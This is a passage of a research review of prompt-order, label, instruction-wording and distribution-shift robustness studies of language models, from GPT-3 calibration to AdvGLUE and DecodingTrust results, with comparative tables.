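| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| TREC (question types) | 60.2 ± 7.6 | 69.7 ± 1.4 |
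| DBPedia (topics) | 84.6 ± 5.8 | 86.9 ± 4.0 |
| CB (inference) | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
| RTE (inference) | 58.7 ± 11.9 | 60.4 ± 8.1 |

This model's largest gains came when the prompt contained no examples. Its zero-shot accuracy rose from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia and from 43.9% to 73.9% on AGNews. Its weights hadn't changed, so about half of the original errors on these two sets must have come from how its probabilities were converted into answers. The gain on RTE was small, so a shifted threshold was probably not the main problem there.

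With two labels, calibration moves the decision threshold but doesn't change how the model ranks reviews from negative to positive. If one order of examples leads the model to rate a bad review as more positive than a good one, no threshold can classify both correctly. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that calibrating every order of two-example prompts raised accuracy a lot, but the variation between orders remained high. The choice of empty input also affects accuracy. One-example SST-2 prompts scored 66.5% uncalibrated, 69.1% when calibrated with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters.

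Lu and colleagues instead tried to pick good orders in advance. They noticed that most bad orders led the model to give nearly everything the same label. Their method first has the model write its own unlabelled test items by continuing the prompt, and then has it classify those items under each order. For each order they compute the entropy of the answers,

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers with a given label. An even split between two labels gives 0.69 and a 90/10 split gives 0.33. Keeping the four orders with the highest entropy raised accuracy by 13% on average, relative to the mean of all orders. For the largest GPT-3 the benefit was uneven, with no change on SST-2 (93.9%) and an increase from 71.2% to 76.3% on Subj. A high score doesn't guarantee correct answers, though, because a model that labelled items by coin toss would also split them evenly.

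### Whether the labels in the examples matter

All of this work assumed that users label their examples correctly. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. They count these as 12 models because they scored each one in two ways. The direct method measures how likely the label is given the text, and the channel method measures how likely the text is given the label.

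Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Performance fell more, by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups they tried, when Min and colleagues kept the labels but replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source. Using random English words as labels lowered the direct models' performance by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model which labels exist, what kind of text to expect and how the text and labels are arranged. This is consistent with GPT-3's large gain from one example on BoolQ.

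Models may still use the labels in their examples even if random labels do little harm. In a two-label task with 16 examples, random labelling leaves about eight of them correct, so the examples favour neither the usual meaning of the labels nor its reverse. A model that already associates "a warm, funny film" with "positive" can keep doing so. Min and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the direct models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly lower their accuracy there.

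Reversing every label is a harder test, because the examples then consistently contradict the usual meaning. Min and colleagues tried this with GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and MetaICL, a small model with extra training on using examples. They found that examples with every label wrong were still better than no examples. GPT-J lost nearly 10% on classification. On the same kind of task, MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit it got from correct examples, and on multiple choice it kept all of it.

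In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels on the examples in the prompt and compared models of different sizes within several families. The test items kept their original correct answers, so a model that fully adopted the reversed labels would score close to 0%. In many of the families, large models were more accurate at first, but their accuracy fell as more labels were reversed, while that of small models hardly changed. The Subj dataset was an exception. Models of every size followed the reversed labels there, and Wei and colleagues could not explain why.

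Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the tests. Random labels give no consistent signal, so a model can fall back on what it learned in training, whereas reversed labels give a consistent signal that larger models are better at picking up. Min and colleagues report results with all labels wrong for two models. Both were comparatively small, and MetaICL's extra training may have taught it to rely on format. Two later experiments support this reading. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models, averaging over 100 runs, and found that where a model beat guessing with correct labels, reversing them usually made its performance significantly worse. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that reversed labels swayed larger models more easily, both before and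 after instruction tuning.

However, the reported results for base GPT-3 conflict. Wei and colleagues found that it did no better than chance on RTE and on QQP, a paraphrase dataset, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose on those tasks. OpenAI had reported 72.9% accuracy for few-shot GPT-3 on RTE. The two experiments used different prompts, which could be enough to explain the gap, given how much prompts mattered in the tests above.

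For someone writing prompts, it isn't obvious whether a robust model should ignore wrong labels or follow them. A model that ignores them is unaffected by an annotator's mistakes, but it also can't learn a company's own rule that "positive" means "needs a reply". Following the labels lets the model learn that rule, but also makes it copy the mistakes.

### Instruction-tuned models without examples

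Instruction tuning offered a way to do without examples, and so to avoid the problems of their order and labels. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes FLAN, a model with 137 billion weights that Google trained on many existing datasets, each rewritten as instructions. To test FLAN on new kinds of task, the researchers grouped the datasets by type of task and left one group out of the training each time. To test inference, for example, they left all the inference datasets out of the instruction tuning.

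Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It also beat few-shot GPT-3 by a large margin on several, including RTE, BoolQ and Adversarial NLI, where examples had helped GPT-3 little. Prompted models could therefore exceed GPT-3's near-chance scores on inference. Those scores might reflect the lack of instruction tuning more than the difficulty of comparing sentences.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports a similar result for T0, which often outperformed models many times its size. The researchers also varied the training and found that including many different prompts was important. This raised the question of whether such models learn to understand instructions in general or learn to recognise many particular ones.

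In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021), Webson and Pavlick wrote over 30 templates for natural language inference, some of them irrelevant or misleading, and combined them with 13 sets of answer words. A misleading template might, to invent an example, ask whether a sentence is grammatical when the correct answer depends on whether it follows from another sentence. Models often learned the task just as quickly with misleading or irrelevant templates as with good ones. The choice of answer words mattered more than the meaning of the instruction.

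The "few-shot" results in that paper come from few-shot fine-tuning, which changes the weights. The model can then learn the task from the training examples, so a misleading instruction may do little harm. A zero-shot model must infer the task from the instruction alone, and Webson and Pavlick describe their evidence on instruction-tuned models in that setting as mixed. Their experiment shows that good performance after training doesn't prove a model understood its prompt, but it doesn't establish that zero-shot models ignore the prompt's meaning.

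### Wordings that the training did not include

For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) had 36 graduate students in language processing write the instructions they would use for a given task, 319 in all. They compared the models' zero-shot performance with these instructions to performance with instructions of the same general type from the models' own training collections. They tested Flan-T5, T0++ and Alpaca (an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA) on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and on 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of short tests.

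The figures below are average accuracies over MMLU and three types of BIG-bench task.

| Model | Weights | Instructions from training | New instructions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 3 billion | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| T0++ | 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca | 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca | 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

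These drops average 3.8 points. The paper's text reports a larger drop of over five points across models, and a drop of 6.9 points for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, where the table shows 2.2. The table is safer to rely on because it breaks the drops down by task.

The loss in accuracy also varied widely between tasks and models. On MMLU, no model lost more than 2.2 points, but on tasks with several categories the smaller Alpaca fell from 32.1% to 16.4%, and on yes/no tasks T0++ fell from 66.1% to 54.7%. Accuracy varied more between new instructions than between familiar ones. For the larger Flan-T5 on BIG-bench question answering, the standard deviation between instructions was 1.8 points for familiar wordings and 8.5 for new ones, though average accuracy fell by only 3.4 points. For a user with one instruction, the choice of wording would therefore matter more than the average drop.

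Sun and colleagues then gave the larger Flan-T5 instructions from its training that belonged to a completely different task but called for the same form of answer. On seven BIG-bench datasets, these wrong instructions produced better results on average than correct instructions that were not used in training. The model seems to have got the form of the answer from the familiar wording, and may have got the rest from the item itself. The performance gap between familiar and new instructions didn't shrink as Flan-T5 models grew from 80 million to 11 billion weights.

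Familiarity may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of instructions also differed in how specific they were. The instructions from training were general templates that served every task of a type, while the students wrote theirs for particular BIG-bench tasks. On MMLU, the students wrote general question-answering instructions, and the gap almost disappeared. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the new MMLU instructions being more similar to familiar ones than the new BIG-bench instructions were, which they found by comparing the models' internal states.

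To fix this, they propose adding a soft prompt, a short series of numbers placed in the model's input where words would normally go. Training adjusts only these numbers, so that instructions with the same meaning produce similar internal states. They report that this consistently improved performance with new instructions.

Adding examples may be a simpler remedy. Sun and colleagues describe parallel work by Gu and colleagues, who tested an instruction-tuned T5 model on 12 tasks after paraphrasing the instructions or dropping words from them. The model was quite sensitive to these changes zero-shot but relatively robust when the prompt included examples. Examples thus reduced the model's dependence on the instruction, but their order and labels also affected its answers.

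### Order and wording in tests from 2025 and 2026

The models in these experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but some of the effects persist in later models. *Order Matters* (2025) varied the choice of examples and their order separately to measure how much each contributed to the variation in scores. It found that order still has a significant effect, and that an order that works well everywhere is hard to identify, as Lu and colleagues had found for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Its summary of the early work mistakenly attributes GPT-3's sensitivity to reliance on examples early in the prompt, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that later ones had more influence. The Lu and Zhao experiments both put the test item last and reordered only the examples before it, so their results don't cover moving the whole block of examples to another part of the prompt.

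Instruction wording also still matters. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) measured how the effect of a wording differs from item to item in four models from two families at two sizes, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Sadrieh also repeats the finding that instruction-tuned models do worse with unseen wordings, but cites Sun and colleagues for it, so this isn't separate confirmation.

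Two wordings can score the same but get different items right because the effect of a wording depends on the item. Statisticians call this an interaction between wording and item. Sadrieh found that the interaction made up 54% of the variability in results on individual items, and that one wording was rarely the best or the worst for all of them. Searching for the single best instruction can therefore remove only part of the problem.

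Sadrieh also tested several ways of training models to be less sensitive to wording. Training on several wordings of each task raised accuracy but didn't reliably make the answers to individual items more stable. For 57% of the weights, at least two wordings produced changes in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total change. Sadrieh's own methods resolve these conflicts before updating the weights. When training could change all the weights, they nearly halved the variation on individual items with little loss of accuracy. Rewarding a model for giving similar answers to different wordings, an idea related to Sun and colleagues' repair, helped only on data like the training data.

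The interaction was strongest on Adversarial NLI and WiC, where it accounted for more than 70% of the variability. GPT-3 had scored close to chance on these two tests. On items this difficult, a model may often assign nearly equal probability to two answers, and a small change in wording would then be enough to change its answer.

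## Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned models on shifted data, from 2022

A fine-tuned model learns a task from one dataset and also picks up the habits of the people who wrote it. A prompted model sees at most a few examples of the task, so its score might drop less when the data comes from a different source. Several groups have tested this since 2022, and their results mostly agree that the drop is smaller for prompted models. It's much less clear that prompted models also score higher on the new data.

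### Question answering on sixteen datasets

Awadalla and colleagues tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other reading comprehension datasets, whose passages come from sources including Amazon reviews, Reddit, the New York Times, CNN, medical articles, film plots and school science textbooks. The models had between 11 million and 175 billion weights and included BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and OPT, Meta's openly released counterpart to GPT-3. Except in the zero-shot tests, every model was either fine-tuned on SQuAD or shown examples from it.

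For each model, they plotted the F1 score on SQuAD against the average F1 score on the other 15 sets, and fitted the reference trend to the fully fine-tuned models. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that trend.

| Method | What happens to the model | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Gets a new output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends, then trains on all of SQuAD | Defines the trend |
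| Few-shot fine-tuning, new output layer | Same, with 16 to 1,024 SQuAD items | Close to the trend |
| Few-shot fine-tuning, prompt | Trains existing weights to write the answer, with 16 to 1,024 items | Above it |
| Few-shot | Sees one or four SQuAD examples in the prompt | Well above it |
| Zero-shot | Sees no examples | Well above it |

Among the models with a new output layer, the type of architecture made no difference. Size mattered little for fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, and two training methods designed to improve robustness had no noticeable effect.

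Prompted models are above the trend in large part because they score lower on SQuAD. The best fully fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best few-shot model, but the two did about equally well on the other 15 sets, so there was little reason to prefer either for text such as Reddit posts. Effective robustness compares a prompted model with a fully fine-tuned model that has the same SQuAD score, and that model is often much smaller or weaker.

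The best evidence that SQuAD training causes the difference comes from GPT models that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned on growing numbers of SQuAD items. As the number rose from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores went up and effective robustness went down. Scores on the other sets may still have risen, but by less than the trend predicts.

Three of the datasets didn't fit the general pattern. On SQuAD-style questions about new Wikipedia articles, all models did nearly as well as on SQuAD, presumably because both datasets draw on Wikipedia. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved quickly once they scored above 70 on SQuAD, so the relation between the two scores isn't linear. On SearchQA, which pairs *Jeopardy!* questions with Google search results, only two of the prompted models had extra robustness, both of them large (GPT-J and OPT with 175 billion weights). The few-shot prompts cut each test passage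 to 200 tokens, which could have removed some answers from long search results. But zero-shot models had the same problem on SearchQA, and Awadalla and colleagues describe no such cut for them.

### Inference and sentiment

*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models that need less training data are also more robust. It used 14 datasets for inference, sentiment and question answering. For inference and sentiment, it compared three ways of using a small BERT model: standard fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a prompt, and zero-shot prompting.

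With little training data, fine-tuning with a prompt gave better results on shifted data, on average, than standard fine-tuning at the same in-distribution score. The advantage shrank as the training set grew and disappeared by about 1,000 examples for inference and 130 for sentiment. This fits what Awadalla and colleagues found for GPT models on SQuAD. But the advantage didn't appear for every pair of datasets. Models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI were no more robust with a prompt than without one.

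The zero-shot results of Liu and colleagues don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because the two groups used different reference lines. Liu and colleagues were surprised that zero-shot models lay on or below the trend for fine-tuning with a prompt, despite having seen no home data. But fine-tuning with a prompt is more robust than standard fine-tuning when data are scarce, so a zero-shot model can lie below that trend and still be above the one for standard fine-tuning. BERT may also be a poor test of zero-shot prompting, because it is trained to fill in blanks, not to continue a text. Liu and colleagues did add text-davinci-001, a much larger model, but they didn't test few-shot prompting, so their results don't bear on that part of the earlier finding.

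Effective robustness can fall even when a model's score on shifted data stays the same. In one side result, larger BERT models trained on SST-2 did better on SST-2 but no better on IMDb, because SST-2 has single sentences and IMDb has whole paragraphs. Their effective robustness fell as a result.

### Few-shot fine-tuning on adversarial text

In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023) used AdvGLUE to test whether few-shot fine-tuning also helps against text altered to make models fail. They fine-tuned ALBERT on 64 examples per label for six sentiment, paraphrase and inference tasks, and compared four methods with full fine-tuning.

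Classic few-shot fine-tuning adds a new output layer. LM-BFF turns the task into filling a blank in a prompt and adds solved examples to the input. PET trains separate models on four different prompts and combines their answers. iPET repeats this over several rounds, using new texts labeled by earlier models to train later ones.

The last column below gives the share of the margin over chance that each method kept. Guessing would average 44.4% over the six tests.

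| Method | Original | AdvGLUE | Relative drop | Margin over chance retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3% | 31% |
| Classic few-shot fine-tuning | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1% | 30% |
| LM-BFF | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9% | 19% |
| PET | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2% | 37% |
| iPET | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1% | 38% |

Classic few-shot fine-tuning had the smallest relative drop of the five methods, but it started from a much lower score, and after correction for chance it did no better than full fine-tuning. With that correction, LM-BFF did worst on both measures, and PET and iPET did best. So training on a few examples with a single prompt didn't protect the model, but combining models trained on several prompts seems to have helped. Full fine-tuning still had the highest absolute score on AdvGLUE.

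Nookala and colleagues also varied the number of training items for LM-BFF from 16 to 256 per label. They report that more items slightly reduced the relative drop on both tasks they tried, but their scores show this only for sentiment, where the drop went from 39.0% to 33.4%. On MNLI, it rose from 28.9% with 16 items per label to 38.6% with 64, and was still 35.6% with 256.

Nookala and colleagues conclude that the robustness found on natural shifts doesn't extend to adversarial text. That may well be right, since AdvGLUE's items exploit weaknesses that models share, and training on less in-distribution data wouldn't necessarily remove them. But the two studies также differ in how they measured robustness. Awadalla and colleagues compared models at equal in-distribution scores, while Nookala and colleagues compared relative drops between models whose in-distribution scores were up to 25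 points apart.

### BOSS

Researchers had also been using pairs of fairly similar datasets. SST and IMDb, a popular pair for testing shifts in sentiment analysis, both contain film reviews. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built a harder benchmark, BOSS, with 20 datasets: one large home dataset and three others for each of five tasks. They took at most one dataset from each kind of source, avoided datasets whose texts were similar in meaning, and preferred those on which a model fine-tuned on the home dataset did worst.

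They compared fine-tuned models with several prompted ones. The table gives some scores for the fine-tuned models (T5, or DeBERTa for named entities) and for text-davinci-003. The few-shot examples come from the home dataset.

| Task | Dataset | Fine-tuned | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (home) | 90.9 | 82.9 | 84.6 |
| | DynaSent, written to fool models | 47.4 | 70.1 | 74.9 |
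| | SemEval, tweets | 49.9 | 66.9 | 68.9 |
| Inference | MNLI (home) | 89.4 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| | Adversarial NLI | 36.2 | 48.4 | 50.9 |
| | WANLI, generated by GPT-3 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 53.3 |
| Named entities | Few-NERD (home) | 79.9 | 39.0 | 48.6 |
| | CoNLL, news | 69.1 | 47.0 | 57.1 |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD (home) | 93.1 | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| | NewsQA | 63.8 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| | SearchQA | 37.5 | 63.7 | 69.6 |

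The fine-tuned models scored highest on every in-distribution dataset. On the 15 shifted datasets, few-shot text-davinci-003 scored higher on nine and the fine-tuned models on six, including all three for named entity recognition. Yuan and colleagues recommend using large prompted models for shifted data, and that advice looks sound for sentiment analysis.

However, the choice of datasets in BOSS favours the prompted models. A dataset was more likely to be included if a fine-tuned model failed on it, but none was chosen because a prompted model failed. For example, the T5 model trained on Amazon reviews scored 92.7% on IMDb, higher than its score on Amazon itself, and IMDb is not in BOSS. With new sources picked at random, prompting would probably have a smaller advantage, or none.

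BOSS also casts doubt on using one straight line to define normal performance. The relation between home and shifted scores was roughly straight for sentiment and named entities but bent for reading comprehension. For inference it was often V-shaped, with scores on Adversarial NLI first falling and then rising as models got better at MNLI. Yuan and colleagues suspect that models learn shortcuts such as word overlap first and the task itself later. When the relation is V-shaped, a straight reference line can make an ordinary model seem unusually robust or fragile.

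### What counts as shifted for a prompted model

NewsQA, which is built from CNN articles, is shifted data for a model fine-tuned on SQuAD, but text-davinci-003 may have been trained on more CNN articles than text resembling SQuAD. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear which of their datasets are new to large language models. They consider a shift confirmed only when the test data appeared after the developer had finished collecting the training text.

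Other researchers have dealt with this in different ways. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its test sets are new to the models. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, defines shifted data as text unlike the model's training data, and uses SST-2 sentences in altered styles, for instance with "doth" in place of "do". Such sentences are unusual for SST-2, but they may not be unusual for a model trained on much of the web, since its training data presumably includes plenty of Shakespeare.

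*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) treats the dataset that researchers fine-tuned the model on or optimised the prompt for as the home dataset, and counts difficult datasets from elsewhere as shifted. Testers can check whether a dataset meets this definition. The drawback is that the same reviews can count as shifted under one prompt but not another, even with the same model.

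This affects how to read all the zero-shot results above. If a zero-shot model hasn't been fitted to SQuAD, it may score lower on NewsQA only because NewsQA is harder or has stricter answer keys. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD faces the same difference in difficulty and also loses the benefit of being tested on the dataset it was trained for. A smaller drop for the zero-shot model is therefore close to what one would expect, even if it has no special ability to handle unfamiliar text.

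### Examples from one source and items from another

With few-shot prompts, testers can at least control how closely the examples match the test items. The most direct comparison is in BOSS, where Yuan and colleagues tested three models zero-shot, with examples from the home dataset, and with examples from the training portion of the shifted dataset. These are the average scores over the ten shifted sets for which all three kinds of prompt are available.

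| Model | Zero-shot | Examples from the home dataset | Examples from the items' own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 34.1 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 57.4 | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 57.1 | 58.6 | 59.7 |

Few-shot prompting still beat zero-shot when the examples came from a different source from the test data, and examples from the same source were no better on average. This is easier to explain if examples mainly show the labels and the form of the answer, as Min and colleagues had argued, than if they work like training data. Amazon reviews show what a sentiment label looks like about as well as tweets do.

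The source of the examples did matter where the form of the answer differed. On NewsQA, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 47.7 zero-shot, 50.4 with SQuAD examples and 56.6 with NewsQA examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that question-answering datasets differ in length and question style, so examples from the same dataset give more precise instructions. For sentiment in tweets, Amazon examples lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's score from 68.3 to 65.3.

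Some of the larger changes in BOSS probably have little to do with where the data came from. On toxicity detection, giving LLaMA examples from Civil Comments raised its score on that dataset from 67.7 to 89.7 but cut its score on AdvCivil, an altered version of the same data, from 43.7 to 20.2. T0, without examples, scored nearly the reverse, with 10.6 on Civil Comments and 80.9 on AdvCivil. The simplest explanation is that LLaMA with examples was labeling almost everything harmless and T0 was labeling almost everything toxic. Comparing only the drop in score from Civil Comments to AdvCivil would make LLaMA look very fragile and T0 extraordinarily robust.

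Examples can also mislead a model when they fit more than one rule. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten models up to eight examples of a statement turned into a question. In an invented example of the same kind, "The dogs near the gate have barked" becomes "Have the dogs near the gate barked?" A model could infer that it should move either the main auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary to the front. Only moving the main auxiliary works for "The dogs that have barked haven't eaten", which should become "Haven't the dogs that have barked eaten?"

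Most of the models did well on new sentences that fit both rules, but their results varied widely on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Size didn't explain the differences. A 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained further on code beat the ordinary 70-billion-parameter version, and code-davinci-002 beat all the other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Text-davinci-003 did worse than text-davinci-002, so Mueller and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may harm this kind of generalisation. They call that finding preliminary, and it rests on only a few models.

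They also put eight MNLI examples in the prompt and tested the models on 600 items from HANS, where guessing entailment from word overlap is right only half the time. These are some of the accuracies when the models did not write out their reasoning.

| Model | Second sentence follows | Second sentence doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 92 | 81 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72 | 91 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97 | 70 |
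| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 94 | 68 |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion weights | 100 | 39 |

BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, had scored between 4% and 16% on the items where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. All the prompted models scored much higher, but most still leaned towards "entailment" when the words overlapped. Training on code gave no clear advantage here. When asked to describe the sentence structure before answering, eight of the ten models became less accurate on the items where the second sentence doesn't follow, with text-davinci-001 falling from 82% to 2%.

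It's hard to say how much the examples caused the model's tendency to associate word overlap with entailment. Mueller and colleagues report no zero-shot scores on HANS, and their zero-shot attempts at the rewriting tasks failed because models changed the verbs or answered "True" or "No". Eight MNLI pairs seem too few to teach this tendency, so the model probably had most of it before the examples were added.

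The range of the training data may matter more than the choice between prompting and fine-tuning. Cui, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *What does the Failure to Reason with "Respectively" in Zero/Few-Shot Settings Tell ...*, tested fine-tuned inference models on sentences like "Ann and Ben were born in Oslo and Rome, respectively" (an invented example). DeBERTa scored 35.0% after training on MNLI alone and 68.5% after training on several inference datasets. The MNLI-only version accepted almost every statement that followed logically from the sentence, but also most of those that wrongly gave one person both birthplaces. The more broadly trained version fell to 43.7% on sentences without the word "respectively", so it had not fully learned how such sentences work.

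For the models of 2025 and 2026, the evidence on mismatched examples is less direct and comes mostly from outside language understanding. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) found that examples from another subject area can improve reasoning, though only under some conditions and more reliably once the number of examples passes a threshold. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gave Qwen3-235B up to 50 addition examples with the wrong sign, such as "×" in place of "+". When the wrong sign was always the same, the model was very sensitive to the prompt at first but became less sensitive with more examples. When the sign kept changing, its sensitivity stayed erratic even with many examples. The experiment used a single arithmetic question, but it suggests that Amazon examples did little harm in BOSS because they differ from tweets in a consistent way, which a model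 may be able to work around.

Users also cannot assume that examples help newer models. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) compares zero-shot scores with five few-shot conditions for eleven instruction-tuned models. Five of the models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and the smallest Gemma 4, scored lower with examples than without them in all five conditions. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights scored 79.1 zero-shot and from 37.3 to 99.2 with examples.

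## Successive GPT, Llama and Qwen versions under altered prompts and questions, 2023 to 2026

The first robustness tests of ChatGPT came out in February 2023, about three months after its release. OpenAI didn't yet offer it through an API, which kept the tests small. Later tests compared dated versions of the same models, so they can show whether a new version handles altered text better than the previous one.

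### ChatGPT and nine other models

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, tested ten models zero-shot on 576 items from AdvGLUE and 1,200 from round 3 of Adversarial NLI. They report an "attack success rate", which seems to be simply the share of altered items a model got wrong, since they list the rate for random guessing as 50% with two labels and 66.7% with three. These are the rates for some of the models.

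| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| DeBERTa | 66.9 | 39.7 | 64.5 | 46.6 | 60.5 | 69.3 |
| Flan-T5 | 40.5 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 68.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.0 | 28.2 | 54.6 | 45.3 | 35.8 | 68.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 44.6 | 55.1 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 62.9 |
| ChatGPT | 39.9 | 18.0 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 24.7 | 55.3 |

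ChatGPT made the fewest errors on all six sets, though on the 148 SST-2 sentences it made only one fewer than Flan-T5. Its lead on QQP was clearer, with 14 errors on 78 items against 22 for text-davinci-002. On Adversarial NLI it got 44.7% right without any examples, about the same as RoBERTa after training on all three rounds.

Without scores for the original items, these figures can't separate robustness from general ability. A model that is better at classifying sentiment would make fewer errors on altered reviews even if the alterations hurt it as much as they hurt a weaker model. Some of the weaker results may have little to do with the alterations. GPT-J and BLOOM, which have 6 and 176 billion weights, had identical error rates on all six sets, which would happen if both gave every item the same label.

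Some altered items also have no clear answer. The sentence "i think you're here for raunchy college humor" is labeled positive in the answer key. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 both classified it as negative, but a human reader might well choose neither. Another item asks whether a question about the best "things" in "Hog Kong" means the same as one about the best "thing" in Hong Kong. The correct answer according to the key is yes, and both models answered no. Items like these inflate the error rates, though nobody has counted them in this sample.

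Wang, Hu and colleagues tested for distribution shift with two datasets released in 2022, because ChatGPT's training text reportedly ended in 2021. On 331 product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart, ChatGPT and DeBERTa, a model with 435 million weights, both had an F1 of 60.6. On 100 medical cases with 50 possible diagnoses, ChatGPT scored 20.2, the two text-davinci models scored 19.6 and 18.9, and no other model scored above 12.3. ChatGPT tended to offer suggestions instead of a definite diagnosis, which makes its answers hard to score. The researchers also concede that the web has plenty of product reviews and medical text, so ChatGPT may have trained on similar material.

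### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on older and newer attacks

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported the missing scores on original items. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's test items and the matching originals, again zero-shot. They used only the March 2023 versions of the models so that others could repeat the work.

The researchers also made a harder set, AdvGLUE++. AdvGLUE's attacks had targeted BERT-like models, so they ran five word-level attacks against three chat models from 2023 (Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna) and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the resulting texts. The scores below are average accuracies, with MNLI counted as two sets.

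| Model | Originals | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++, from Alpaca | AdvGLUE++, from Vicuna | AdvGLUE++, from StableVicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4 | 87.6 | 78.2 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 |
| Best model on AdvGLUE's leaderboard | 92.7 | 65.8 | | | |

On AdvGLUE, GPT-4 lost 9.4 points and GPT-3.5 lost 11.8, while the leaderboard model lost 26.9. The comparison with the leaderboard model favours the GPT models, because AdvGLUE's items target the weaknesses of an earlier kind of model. On new items built by attacking newer stand-in models, GPT-4 lost 24 to 32 points. Its lead over GPT-3.5 was 8.5 points on the original items and 10.8 on AdvGLUE, but only 3.6 to 8.6 on the new items. So GPT-4's extra robustness on AdvGLUE didn't carry over to stronger attacks, and a good AdvGLUE score is weak evidence of how a newer model performs in the worst case.

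AdvGLUE++, by contrast, may exaggerate how fragile models are. On QQP, GPT-4 got 91.9% of the original items and 92.2% of AdvGLUE's items right, but only 23.1% of the items made with Alpaca. GPT-3.5 got 24.6% of those items right. Guessing would get 50%, so either the attacks were extremely effective on both models or some of them changed the correct answer. If a word swap turns two equivalent questions into different ones, a model that correctly labels them as different is marked wrong. The 100% success rate for one attack on GPT-3.5 with texts made using Vicuna probably depends on very few items, since the neighbouring rates include 81.82% and 88.24%, which match 9 out of 11 and 15 out of 17.

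The wording of the instruction could affect accuracy more than the attacks did. With a more detailed task description, GPT-3.5's accuracy on unaltered QQP items fell from 85.4% to 61.1%, while AdvGLUE's alterations had lowered it by only 3.4 points on the same task. A prompt warning that an adversary might have tampered with the text barely changed GPT-4's accuracy on AdvGLUE (from 78.2% to 78.4%) and lowered GPT-3.5's from 67.4% to 64.1%.

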